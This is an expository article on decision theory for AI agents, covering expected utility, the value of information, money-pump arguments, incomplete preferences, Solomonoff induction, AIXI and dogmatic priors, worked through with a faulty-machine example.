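# Decision theory for AI agents: acting under uncertainty, reasoning about one's own location, and keeping goals through self-modification

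## The parts of a rational agent and how it decides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Most of the theory was developed with people in mind, but programs that act on their own raise questions that rarely come up for people. Such a program may not know which of several running copies it is. Other agents may be able to predict its choice by running its code. It may also be able to rewrite that code, including the part that specifies its goals.

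Anyone who specifies an agent of this kind, or judges an existing one, has to justify the numbers it uses to weigh outcomes and possibilities, choose what it believes before it sees any evidence, settle how its actions bear on the world, and decide how it should handle copies of itself and changes to its own goals. Each of these steps starts from a standard account of choice, which one small example can explain.

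### A machine that may be faulty

An agent looks after a machine that has a 20% chance of a hidden fault. A repair costs 3 and removes any fault. An unrepaired fault costs 10. Decision theorists split a problem like this into acts, states, and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the agent. States are the conditions outside its control that affect the result. Outcomes are what each act leads to in each state.

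| Act | Cost if there is a fault (20%) | Cost if there is no fault (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The table leaves out details, such as how severe a fault is and how long a repair takes. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book made such tables standard, wanted the states and outcomes to include everything relevant to the agent, and he called problems described that fully "grand world" problems. Real agents solve simplified "small world" versions. According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce holds that solving the simplified version is rational as long as the agent has good reason to think the full problem would have the same answer.

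Two sets of numbers go into the table. A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, so this agent has a credence of 0.2 in a fault. A utility function is a numerical scale of how good outcomes are by the agent's own lights. Here utility is simply cost with a minus sign, which makes the outcomes worth 0, −3 and −10. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

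EU(A) = P(s₁) × U(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × U(A, s₂) + …

A is the act; s₁, s₂ and so on are the states; P(s) is the credence in a state; and U(A, s) is the utility of what A leads to in that state. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, and repairing has −3 whatever the state. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the agent leaves the machine alone. Repairing would have the higher expected utility only if the credence in a fault rose above 0.3, because doing nothing would then have an expected utility below −3.

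The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Dividing every utility by 10 and adding 1 turns −10, −3 and 0 into 0, 0.7 and 1, and doing nothing still has the higher expected utility, 0.8 to 0.7. But the relative spacing of the utilities matters. If the utility of repair were −1 instead of −3, the outcomes would keep their order, yet repair would be the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella: two scales that rank the outcomes identically can lead to opposite advice. A designer therefore needs a reason for giving an agent utilities, which contain more information than a ranking.

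An agent can choose well without doing any of this arithmetic. Thoma distinguishes between using the theory to guide a choice and using it to judge one. A program with the fixed rule "leave it alone" makes the right choice here, even though it calculates nothing.

### What a sensor is worth

Suppose the agent can now consult a sensor that sounds an alarm for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of healthy ones. The agent's credences before the reading are its prior. The usual rule for revising them is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1.

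Before the reading there are four possibilities. The agent's credence is 0.18 in a fault with an alarm, 0.02 in a fault without one, 0.08 in a false alarm, and 0.72 in a healthy machine and no alarm. When the alarm sounds, only the 0.18 and the 0.08 survive. They sum to 0.26, and dividing by that figure gives a credence in a fault of about 69%. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation on one line, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

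P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

At 69%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 6.9, so the agent repairs the machine. If there is no alarm, the credence in a fault falls to 0.02/0.74, just under 3%, and the agent leaves the machine alone. Before the reading, the agent has a 26% chance of paying 3 for a repair and a 2% chance of paying 10 for a fault that the sensor missed. Its expected cost is therefore 0.78 + 0.20 = 0.98, compared with 2 without the sensor, so the agent should pay up to 1.02 for the sensor. A perfect sensor would reduce the expected cost to 0.6, so no information about the fault can be worth more than 1.4.

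The sensor will sometimes make things worse. In 8% of cases a healthy machine sets off the alarm and the agent wastes 3. In 18% of cases the alarm catches a fault and saves 7. The expected gain is 1.26 and the expected loss is 0.24, so the net expected gain is again 1.02. Pettigrew (2024) stresses in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that true evidence can mislead like this, so it is not obvious that free evidence is always worth having. A theorem establishes that it is, at least in expectation and under certain conditions. Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 proof, but Pettigrew credits Janina Hosiasson with an earlier one from 1931, and Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s that he never published.

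Skyrms gives a short version of the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every possible reading, while an agent that waits can pick the best act for each. The expected value of waiting is therefore never lower than that of choosing now, and it is higher whenever some reading would make the original choice a mistake. If no reading would, the evidence is worth nothing. For example, an alarm from a sensor that was right only 60% of the time would raise the credence in a fault to about 27%. That is below the 30% needed to act, so the agent would never act on the alarm.

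We can derive the same result without mentioning changes in credence. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history of observations. With one reading and two acts, there are four policies.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always repair | 3 |
| Never repair | 2 |
| Repair only after an alarm | 0.98 |
| Repair only if there is no alarm | 4.02 |

Repairing only after an alarm is the ex ante optimal policy, meaning the one the agent would choose before learning which situation it is in. In this example, the agent does the same thing if it waits for the reading, conditionalizes on it and then takes the best act. The two approaches can lead to different acts when others predict the agent or when it runs in several copies.

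### Assumptions that a program breaks

The theorem assumes that taking the reading does not change the state. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights a match to make sure that it is dry. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will later conditionalize correctly and then choose the best act. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that even when these conditions hold, someone who wants to read a crime novel for its suspense has good reason to turn down a free summary of the plot. One can reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one, in which case the example shows only that the same acts must be available before and after the evidence comes in.

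People meet such conditions often enough for the calculation to be useful. A program puts four deeper assumptions at risk.

The calculation places the agent outside the world it models, using the same credence in a fault, 0.2, whatever the agent is about to do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on, so her choice is a fact about that environment, and other facts may depend on how she chooses. A manufacturer able to run the agent's program in advance might skip the final inspection for any customer whose agent always repairs. The chance of a fault would then vary with the agent's policy, and the designer would have to specify how the agent should treat that link when it works out what its actions change.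 Emmy is also smaller than her world and cannot store a complete model of it, which causes a problem at an earlier step, the choice of a prior.

It also assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Suppose the fault is a bug in the machine's control software, and the agent has read the source code. Whether the bug is there then follows from what the agent knows. The rules of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so a 20% credence that the bug is there counts as an error even if checking the code would take a year. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of betting on the fiftieth digit of π before calculating it. An agent with limited computing time needs some way to be uncertain about such facts, and its designer faces this problem when choosing a prior and a way of learning.

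Another assumption is that the agent exists only once. An operator might instead start the program once if the machine is healthy and twice if it is faulty, with neither run remembering the other. Each run must then decide whether its credence in a fault is still 20%. One well-known rule keeps it at 20%, while the main rival raises it to a third, above the 30% at which repair became the better choice. Specifying the agent includes choosing how it assigns probabilities to who it is and when it is. A separate step is specifying how several copies should choose when they share a decision, because the consequences of a choice may depend on how many of them make it.

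Finally, the figure of 1.02 holds only if the agent reading the sensor next week has the same utility function as the agent that bought it. Suppose an update before then leads it to count a repair as costing 8. It will ignore the alarm, because the expected cost of not repairing, 6.9, is now lower than the cost of a repair. Judged by the original utility function, the sensor was then a waste of money. In the standard setup, an agent's actions affect only its environment. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls this unrealistic for an agent that is part of that environment, and models actions that also change how the agent will choose in future. If an agent can take such actions, its designer has to decide whether to evaluate a change by the old utility function or the new one. Further questions are whether rationality requires an agent to keep its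 goals, how to check that a rewritten successor still serves them, and how to ensure that people can correct them.

### Features that designers have to choose

Engineers can do things to a program that nobody can do to a person, such as stopping it and resuming it later from a saved state on other hardware, starting many copies, deleting part of its memory or changing its code. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes software agents that outlive the model or machine running them, and raises the question of which process is the original when two processes have copies of the same memory. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

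Anyone who has the agent's source code may also be able to simulate the agent to learn what it will do. This can help the agent as well as make it vulnerable. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that simulation makes better outcomes possible for both sides when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated agent, but that it leaves both strictly worse off in some other games.

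Economists mostly take an agent's identity, beliefs and preferences as given. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who build AI systems have to choose all three. For example, they have to decide what counts as one agent. A self-driving car may get the same software updates as every other car of its make, based partly on data from those cars, which makes it awkward to treat each car as a separate agent. Yet an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. The boundary of the agent can also differ from one function to another, since cars could share all their data and still make selfish driving decisions, or the reverse.

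As part of the same choice, a designer decides how the system's memory works, which can range from forgetting everything immediately to instantly sharing all data among all its parts. Conitzer suggests that if an operator wipes one part's memory each time it starts to serve a new user, it may make sense to count that part as a new agent each time.

Beliefs are among the design choices because, for agents that forget, people still disagree about which credences are right, even when they agree on every probability governing the outside world. A designer can avoid the dispute by dropping credences and comparing policies directly, as in the table of four. Conitzer takes that option seriously but thinks that in complicated environments it helps greatly to keep forming beliefs separate from acting on them, partly because researchers already have good tools for each. The faulty machine example supports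 his view. With twenty yes-or-no sensors, there are about a million possible combinations of readings, and the number of policies is 2 to the power of about a million. An agent can avoid listing them all by working out its credence in a fault and comparing it with 0.3.

Preferences also have to come from somewhere, often from several people. In Conitzer's example, one person judges that saving 100 patients of one type is worth as much as saving 103 of another. Others will give different ratios, but the system needs a single scale. Someone also had to choose the costs of 3 and 10, and the owner who pays for repairs might well choose different figures from the worker who stands next to the machine.

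## Justifying the utility function and the probabilities

The faulty-machine example assumed that the agent has a single scale for costs and a definite credence in a fault. A designer could build an agent with neither. It might keep several scales and never combine them, or judge each pair of options separately. Decision theorists defend the standard setup by proving that an agent whose preferences fit certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, and then arguing that an agent that breaks the axioms will throw away things it values.

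### What the representation theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It deals with preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities, and has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
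- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms also let us measure utilities from preferences between gambles, which carry information that a ranking of outcomes alone lacks. Suppose paying nothing has a utility of 1 and paying 10 has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between paying 3 for a repair and a gamble with a 70% chance of paying nothing and a 30% chance of paying 10, the repair has a utility of 0.7. A more cautious agent might be indifferent only when the chance of paying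 nothing is 90%, which gives the repair a utility of 0.9. Doing nothing still has a utility of 0.8, so this agent repairs the machine.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which is more reasonable for a roulette wheel than for a hidden fault. Savage's theorem derives both the probabilities and the utility function from preferences. If an agent would rather bet on a fault than on a fair die landing on six, with the same prize for either bet, its credence in a fault is above one in six. Savage's axioms ensure that all such comparisons fit a single probability function. The sure-thing principle, his counterpart to the independence axiom, requires an agent choosing between two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same outcome.

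Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that neither theorem mentions losses or exploitation. The theorems establish what follows from the axioms, but whether an agent should obey the axioms needs a separate argument.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. A trader can exploit these preferences with a series of trades called a money pump. The agent starts with A. The trader offers C in exchange for A and a payment of 1, then B for C and another 1, then A for B and another 1. The agent accepts every time and ends up with A again, 3 poorer.

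An agent that knows all three offers in advance can do better. It foresees that trading for B would lead it to buy back A, so it stops after the first trade. It then has C, which it prefers to A even at a cost of 1. But *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a different series of offers that exploits even an agent with foresight. The agent again starts with A. Accepting any offer ends the trading, and refusing all three lets it keep A for free.

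| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 1 to end the trading | A, 1 poorer | B |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A |

The agent works backwards from the last row. It would accept offer 3, so refusing offer 2 means ending up with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore means ending up with B, and the agent pays 1 to keep what it already had. A longer series of such offers can cost it over a million dollars.

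The same method works against an agent that breaks independence. Suppose it prefers X to Y, but prefers a coin flip between Y and Z to a coin flip between X and Z. It holds the flip between Y and Z, and knows that if it wins Y, a trader will offer to swap Y for X. It would accept, so it effectively holds the flip between X and Z, which it likes less. It will pay a small fee to keep the trader away, although it could have kept the flip between Y and Z for free by refusing the swap.

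These agents could avoid wasting money by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. But the agent with circular preferences would then have to turn down C at offer 3 even though it prefers C to A, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's own preference. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, judges choices by an agent's basic desires, such as the desire for money, rather than by its preferences between complete outcomes. On this view, wasting money is a mistake, but the agent could avoid it by ignoring its preferences at the crucial moment or changing them temporarily. Only an agent that wants to keep its choice dispositions stable over time and across contexts has a reason to reject these solutions, so she concludes that the axioms bind only such agents. A designer will usually want that stability whether or not the agent does, because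 tests are a poor guide to how a system will behave if its preferences shift with the context.

### Betting against incoherent credences

Bookmakers can exploit inconsistent credences in a similar way. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 in a fault and 0.7 in no fault, when the two should sum to 1. It regards 2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 10 if there is a fault, and 7 for a ticket that pays 10 if there is none. A bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent for 9. One of them must win, so the agent pays out 10 and loses 1 whether or not there is a fault. If the credences summed to more than 1, the bookmaker would sell the tickets to the agent instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an agent is vulnerable to one of this kind if and only if its credences break the rules of probability.

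A related argument supports conditionalization. The alarm in the earlier example should raise the credence in a fault from 20% to about 69%. Suppose the bookmaker knows that this agent will raise it only to 50%. Before the reading, the bookmaker charges 6.90 for a ticket that pays 10 if there is a fault, with a full refund if the alarm stays silent. The agent's own fair price is 6.92, so it buys. It also pays 0.26 for a ticket that pays 1 if the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds, the agent collects 1 but now values the fault ticket at only 5. It sells the ticket back at that price and is 1.16 down. If the alarm stays silent, it gets its refund and is 0.26 down. (Agents that lose their memories between bets need separate treatment.)

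Both arguments assume that the agent will buy or sell a bet at the same price. A cautious agent might pay at most 1 for the fault ticket but charge at least 3 for it, and pay at most 7 for the other ticket but charge at least 9. No bookmaker can then guarantee a profit from the pair. In effect, the agent has a range of credences, from 0.1 to 0.3, and its preferences between bets are incomplete.

An agent that is cautious about unknown odds can still lose money if its preferences are complete. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red and half black than on one whose mix they do not know, whichever colour wins. No single set of credences fits that pattern, since red and black from the unknown urn would each need a credence below a half. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, show that this pattern leads to a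 money pump. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and offers to reveal whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red pays the same from either urn. If they differ, a bet on red from the unknown urn pays the same as a bet on black from the known one. Once the agent learns that the colours differ, it must like black from the known urn at least as much as red, or the reverse. In the first case, the agent will like red from the unknown urn at least as much as red from the known urn whatever it learns, although it began by preferring the known urn. In the second case, the same reversal happens with the bets on black. An agent that foresees this will pay to avoid the information.

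### Options that the agent cannot rank

Completeness is the most disputed of the four axioms. Suppose an agent serves both the owner who pays for repairs and the worker who stands next to the machine. It prefers one maintenance plan to another only if both people do. The two people score three plans as follows.

| Plan | Owner's score | Worker's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| A+ | 7 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 |

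Both people put A+ above A, so the agent does too. They disagree about B, so the agent doesn't rank B against A or A+. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A+, the slightly improved A, to B. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, which adding a dollar to one side may not settle. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) finds that such cases need not make rational choice impossible.

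*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems should not assume completeness when the person they assist has competing utilities. It also criticises the data used to align models, because the people who supply it must choose between two alternatives and cannot call them incomparable.

Gaps in an agent's ranking can lead it to a worse outcome. The agent may swap A+ for B because it does not prefer A+ to B. It may then swap B for A for the same reason, which leaves both people worse off than if it had done nothing. But it could also refuse the second swap. Gustafsson therefore constructs a series of four offers that pushes the agent into paying. Suppose each payment of 1 lowers both scores by 1. As before, accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing all four leaves the agent with A+.

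| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 1 to end the trading | A+ less 1 | A+ less 2, or B |
| 2. Pay 2 to end the trading | A+ less 2 | B |
| 3. Swap A+ for B | B | A+, or B less 1 |
| 4. Swap A+ for B and pay 1 | B less 1 | A+ |

Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle of precaution: accept an option if refusing it could lead to something worse and could not lead to anything better. At offer 4 the agent might choose either option, so by refusing offer 3 it would risk ending up with B less 1. It would therefore accept offer 3. At offer 2 it would then face a choice between A+ less 2 and B, and might again choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to A+ less 2 and could not lead to anything better than A+ less 1, so the agent pays 1 immediately.

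Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, this rule stops it from accepting A. In the longer series, refusing B would stop it from accepting B less 1, so it can refuse all four offers safely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a more formal rule from Petersen that also protects agents with incomplete preferences.

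Thornley also proves that his rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. An agent that foresaw both options would therefore have taken X.

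In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to care about the past when it chooses between B and A. It can no longer get A+, so the lost chance is a sunk cost. He adds that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the rule, since an agent could avoid them just as well by completing its preferences.

His objection is stronger against a person who reconsiders at every step than against a designer. A policy can make an agent's actions depend on its whole history, and the designer can choose the policy for reasons that the agent need not rediscover later. But the rule requires the agent to remember what it has refused, so a copy restarted without that record could make the losing swap.

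Another worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would gain by committing to certain trades in advance, and would thereby complete its preferences. One reply in the discussion of *Why not subagents* describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and ranks anchovy against neither. If the agent has mushroom and knows it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni, a rule like Thornley's already requires it to make at least the first trade, so a commitment adds nothing. When no such sequence is available, the agent can still treat anchovy and mushroom as unranked. Some proposals for getting agents to accept shutdown rely on gaps like these.

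### Whether capable agents will maximise expected utility

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas many people who study AI risk want to know what advanced systems will do. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that agents are open to exploitation unless they maximise expected utility, and others inferred that capable systems would become maximisers. Thornley holds that no theorem supports this. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the inference, though he suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works. His objection begins with the continuity axiom, which an agent breaks if it won't accept any added risk of disaster for any ordinary gain. Such an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster and would also pay a penny to avoid a 0.001% risk, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

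Bales also doubts that complete protection is worth the effort. Money pumps matter only if someone knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to trade and wants to exploit it. Even a perfectly coherent agent can be cheated with false information. Exact expected-utility calculations soon become intractable, and developers could spend the same effort on other abilities. Company boards survive fierce competition even though majority voting can produce cycles. Two of three members may prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar point about credences. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and it saves effort. Bales leaves open the possibility that the balance could change for programs whose source code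 other agents can read.

Predicting that a system will maximise expected utility is not very informative, even if correct, without some account of what the system values. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent is maximising expected utility if it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. Bales predicts only that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them.

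### Which axioms to require

There is a strong case for banning circular preferences and for requiring a weak form of independence, under which an agent that prefers X to Y never prefers a gamble with Y to the same gamble with X in place of Y. An agent that violates either requirement can avoid the resulting losses only by acting against its preferences or changing them. Gustafsson's arguments for these two requirements do not assume completeness, unlike his arguments for full transitivity and the stronger forms of independence. Coherent credences are a sensible requirement wherever the agent's decisions amount to bets, although an agent with limited computing time will have to concentrate on the inconsistencies that affect large or frequent choices.

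Completeness is a design choice. It has few drawbacks when an agent looks after one machine for one owner. When an agent serves people who disagree, completing the ranking means deciding how much each person counts. Averaging the scores in the table puts B ahead of A+ by 6 to 5.5, while counting the owner's score twice puts A+ ahead by 6 to about 5.3. A designer who leaves the ranking incomplete has to specify what the agent does when it cannot rank its options, such as asking someone or keeping to the current plan.

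The designer also chooses whether the agent's preferences satisfy continuity. An agent that gives preventing deaths absolute priority over saving money violates it, and would spend its entire budget to cut a risk of death from one in a billion to one in two billion. An agent that assigns a death a very large but finite disutility would make similar decisions about ordinary risks without spending its whole budget on such a tiny reduction.

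The axioms put almost no limits on which utilities and probabilities an agent assigns. For example, if one machine in five is faulty, an agent can start with a credence of 0.9 that a given machine is faulty and still be coherent.

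## Choosing a prior and learning from evidence

If one machine in five is faulty, a designer can start the agent with a credence of 0.2 that a given machine is faulty. But most agents will also meet situations for which nobody has collected frequencies. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general-purpose prior that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the observations come from and gives shorter programs more weight.

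### A prior over every program

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, traces the proposal to two old ideas. Epicurus taught that we should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. To combine them, imagine feeding random coin flips, as a program, to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

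M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A given 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, because all ten coin flips have to match it. A string of a million ones has a fairly high prior, since a short program prints it. A typical random string of that length has a tiny prior, since any program that prints it has to list the digits.

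Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has observed about a machine. One is 10 bits long and describes a healthy machine, and the other is 12 bits long and describes a faulty one. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so the agent's credence in a fault is 20%.

Solomonoff proved that an agent with this prior learns to predict well if some program can compute the true probabilities. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the result for sequences of zeros and ones. The squared differences between the agent's forecasts and the true probabilities, added up over an infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most ½ × ln 2 × K, plus a constant, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If K is 1,000, the bound is about 347, ignoring the constant. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1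 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 35,000, however long the sequence runs.

The proof is short when the sequence involves no chance. Let a be the probability the agent gave to the symbol that came next. The squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. Adding ln a over all steps gives the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, and that product is the prior probability of the whole sequence. This prior is at least 2^(−K), because the shortest program alone contributes that much. The total squared error is therefore at most ½ K ln 2.

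The choice of machine has a limited effect on these predictions, because one universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. Switching machines therefore lengthens each program by at most the translator's length.

### AIXI

In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from predicting to acting, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His agent, AIXI, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each action. It chooses its action in cycle k by this rule:

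aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₖ | The action in cycle k |
| oₖ, rₖ | The observation and reward that follow it |
| m | The last cycle of the agent's life |
| U | A universal Turing machine |
| q | A program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards |
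| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| argmax | The action that makes the rest of the expression largest |

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. The alternating Σ and max signs mean that the agent averages over what it might observe in each cycle and assumes that it will then take the best available action. Given the two programs above, and with the costs from the machine example as negative rewards, AIXI leaves the machine alone.

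No computer can carry out this calculation. A program that has printed nothing so far may be stuck in a loop or about to print the next observation, and no general method can determine which. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that even a procedure that can revise its answer forever would not always settle on AIXI's action, partly because it cannot detect ties between actions. A procedure that eventually settles exists for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, but nobody can tell when its answer has become reliable. Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps. It needs computing time on the order of t × 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t for l = 100.

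AIXI is therefore useful only as an ideal. Because it has unlimited computing power, it avoids the uncertainty about logical facts that any real program has. Its other problems affect Bayesian agents in general.

### A prior that prevents exploration

In a different programming language, the two programs for the machine might both be 11 bits long. The agent's credence in a fault would then be 50%, and it would repair the machine. An agent that only makes predictions sees what happens next, whatever it predicts, and corrects itself. But an agent that always repairs its machines may never learn how they would have run without repair.

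Leike and Hutter take this to an extreme in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Rewards range from 0 to 1. They choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct a world that behaves like the usual mixture of all programs while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Their "dogmatic" prior gives this world a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number, so every computable world still has some weight.

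If ε is 0.01, the punishing world starts out 100 times as probable as the usual mixture. Both predict the same observations while the agent obeys, so the evidence never changes that ratio. The agent is 99% sure that deviating leads to zero reward forever, so it expects at most 1/101, just under 0.01, from deviating. It will obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half. Watching other agents deviate unharmed would not change its mind, because the punishing world can predict that too.

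The agent does learn the true value of its own policy. It is wrong only about actions that it never takes.

It is hard to find a rule that excludes this prior, even though Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machine behind it is unnatural. Requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine doesn't exclude it. With ε at 0.01, a 7-bit translator lets the dogmatic machine run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

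Forcing the agent to explore would overcome a bad prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine defines the prior. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard it meets is also weak, since an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap and then collecting as much of the little remaining reward as it can. For an agent that controls real machinery, it is probably better to build more knowledge into the prior and let people decide which experiments are safe.

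### When none of the hypotheses is true

A real agent can consider only a small fraction of all programs, and the truth may not be among them. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and gives each possibility a credence of ½. In fact the coin alternates, starting with heads. After the first toss, the agent's credence in the 60% coin rises to 0.6, so its forecast for heads is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The next toss lands tails, which brings the forecast back to 0.5. The forecast will switch between 0.5 and 0.52 forever, and it will be 0.52 only before tosses that land tails.

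If the agent had given strict alternation a credence of just one in a million, it would have favoured that hypothesis after 20 tosses.

An agent can also become confident and wrong because it hasn't considered the true hypothesis. Suppose it considers only that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. The coin lands heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin. There are 100 more heads than tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5. The agent's odds are now about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

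### Worlds that contain other learners

AIXI considers every computable world, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI. Less powerful agents have the same problem, because an agent that must be more powerful than whatever it models cannot model another agent as powerful as itself.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game will learn to predict each other if each gives some prior probability to the strategy the other actually uses. They called this condition a grain of truth. The players then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy alone. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that set.

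*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The example starts with a set of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies will also play one of them. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the player's best response may no longer be in the set.

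Their general solution gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether program T outputs 1 with a probability above p, even when T itself consults the oracle. This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering this question at random. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition allows either answer in such a borderline case. The strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle include all ordinary computable strategies, as well as best responses for Bayesian players who consider the whole set.

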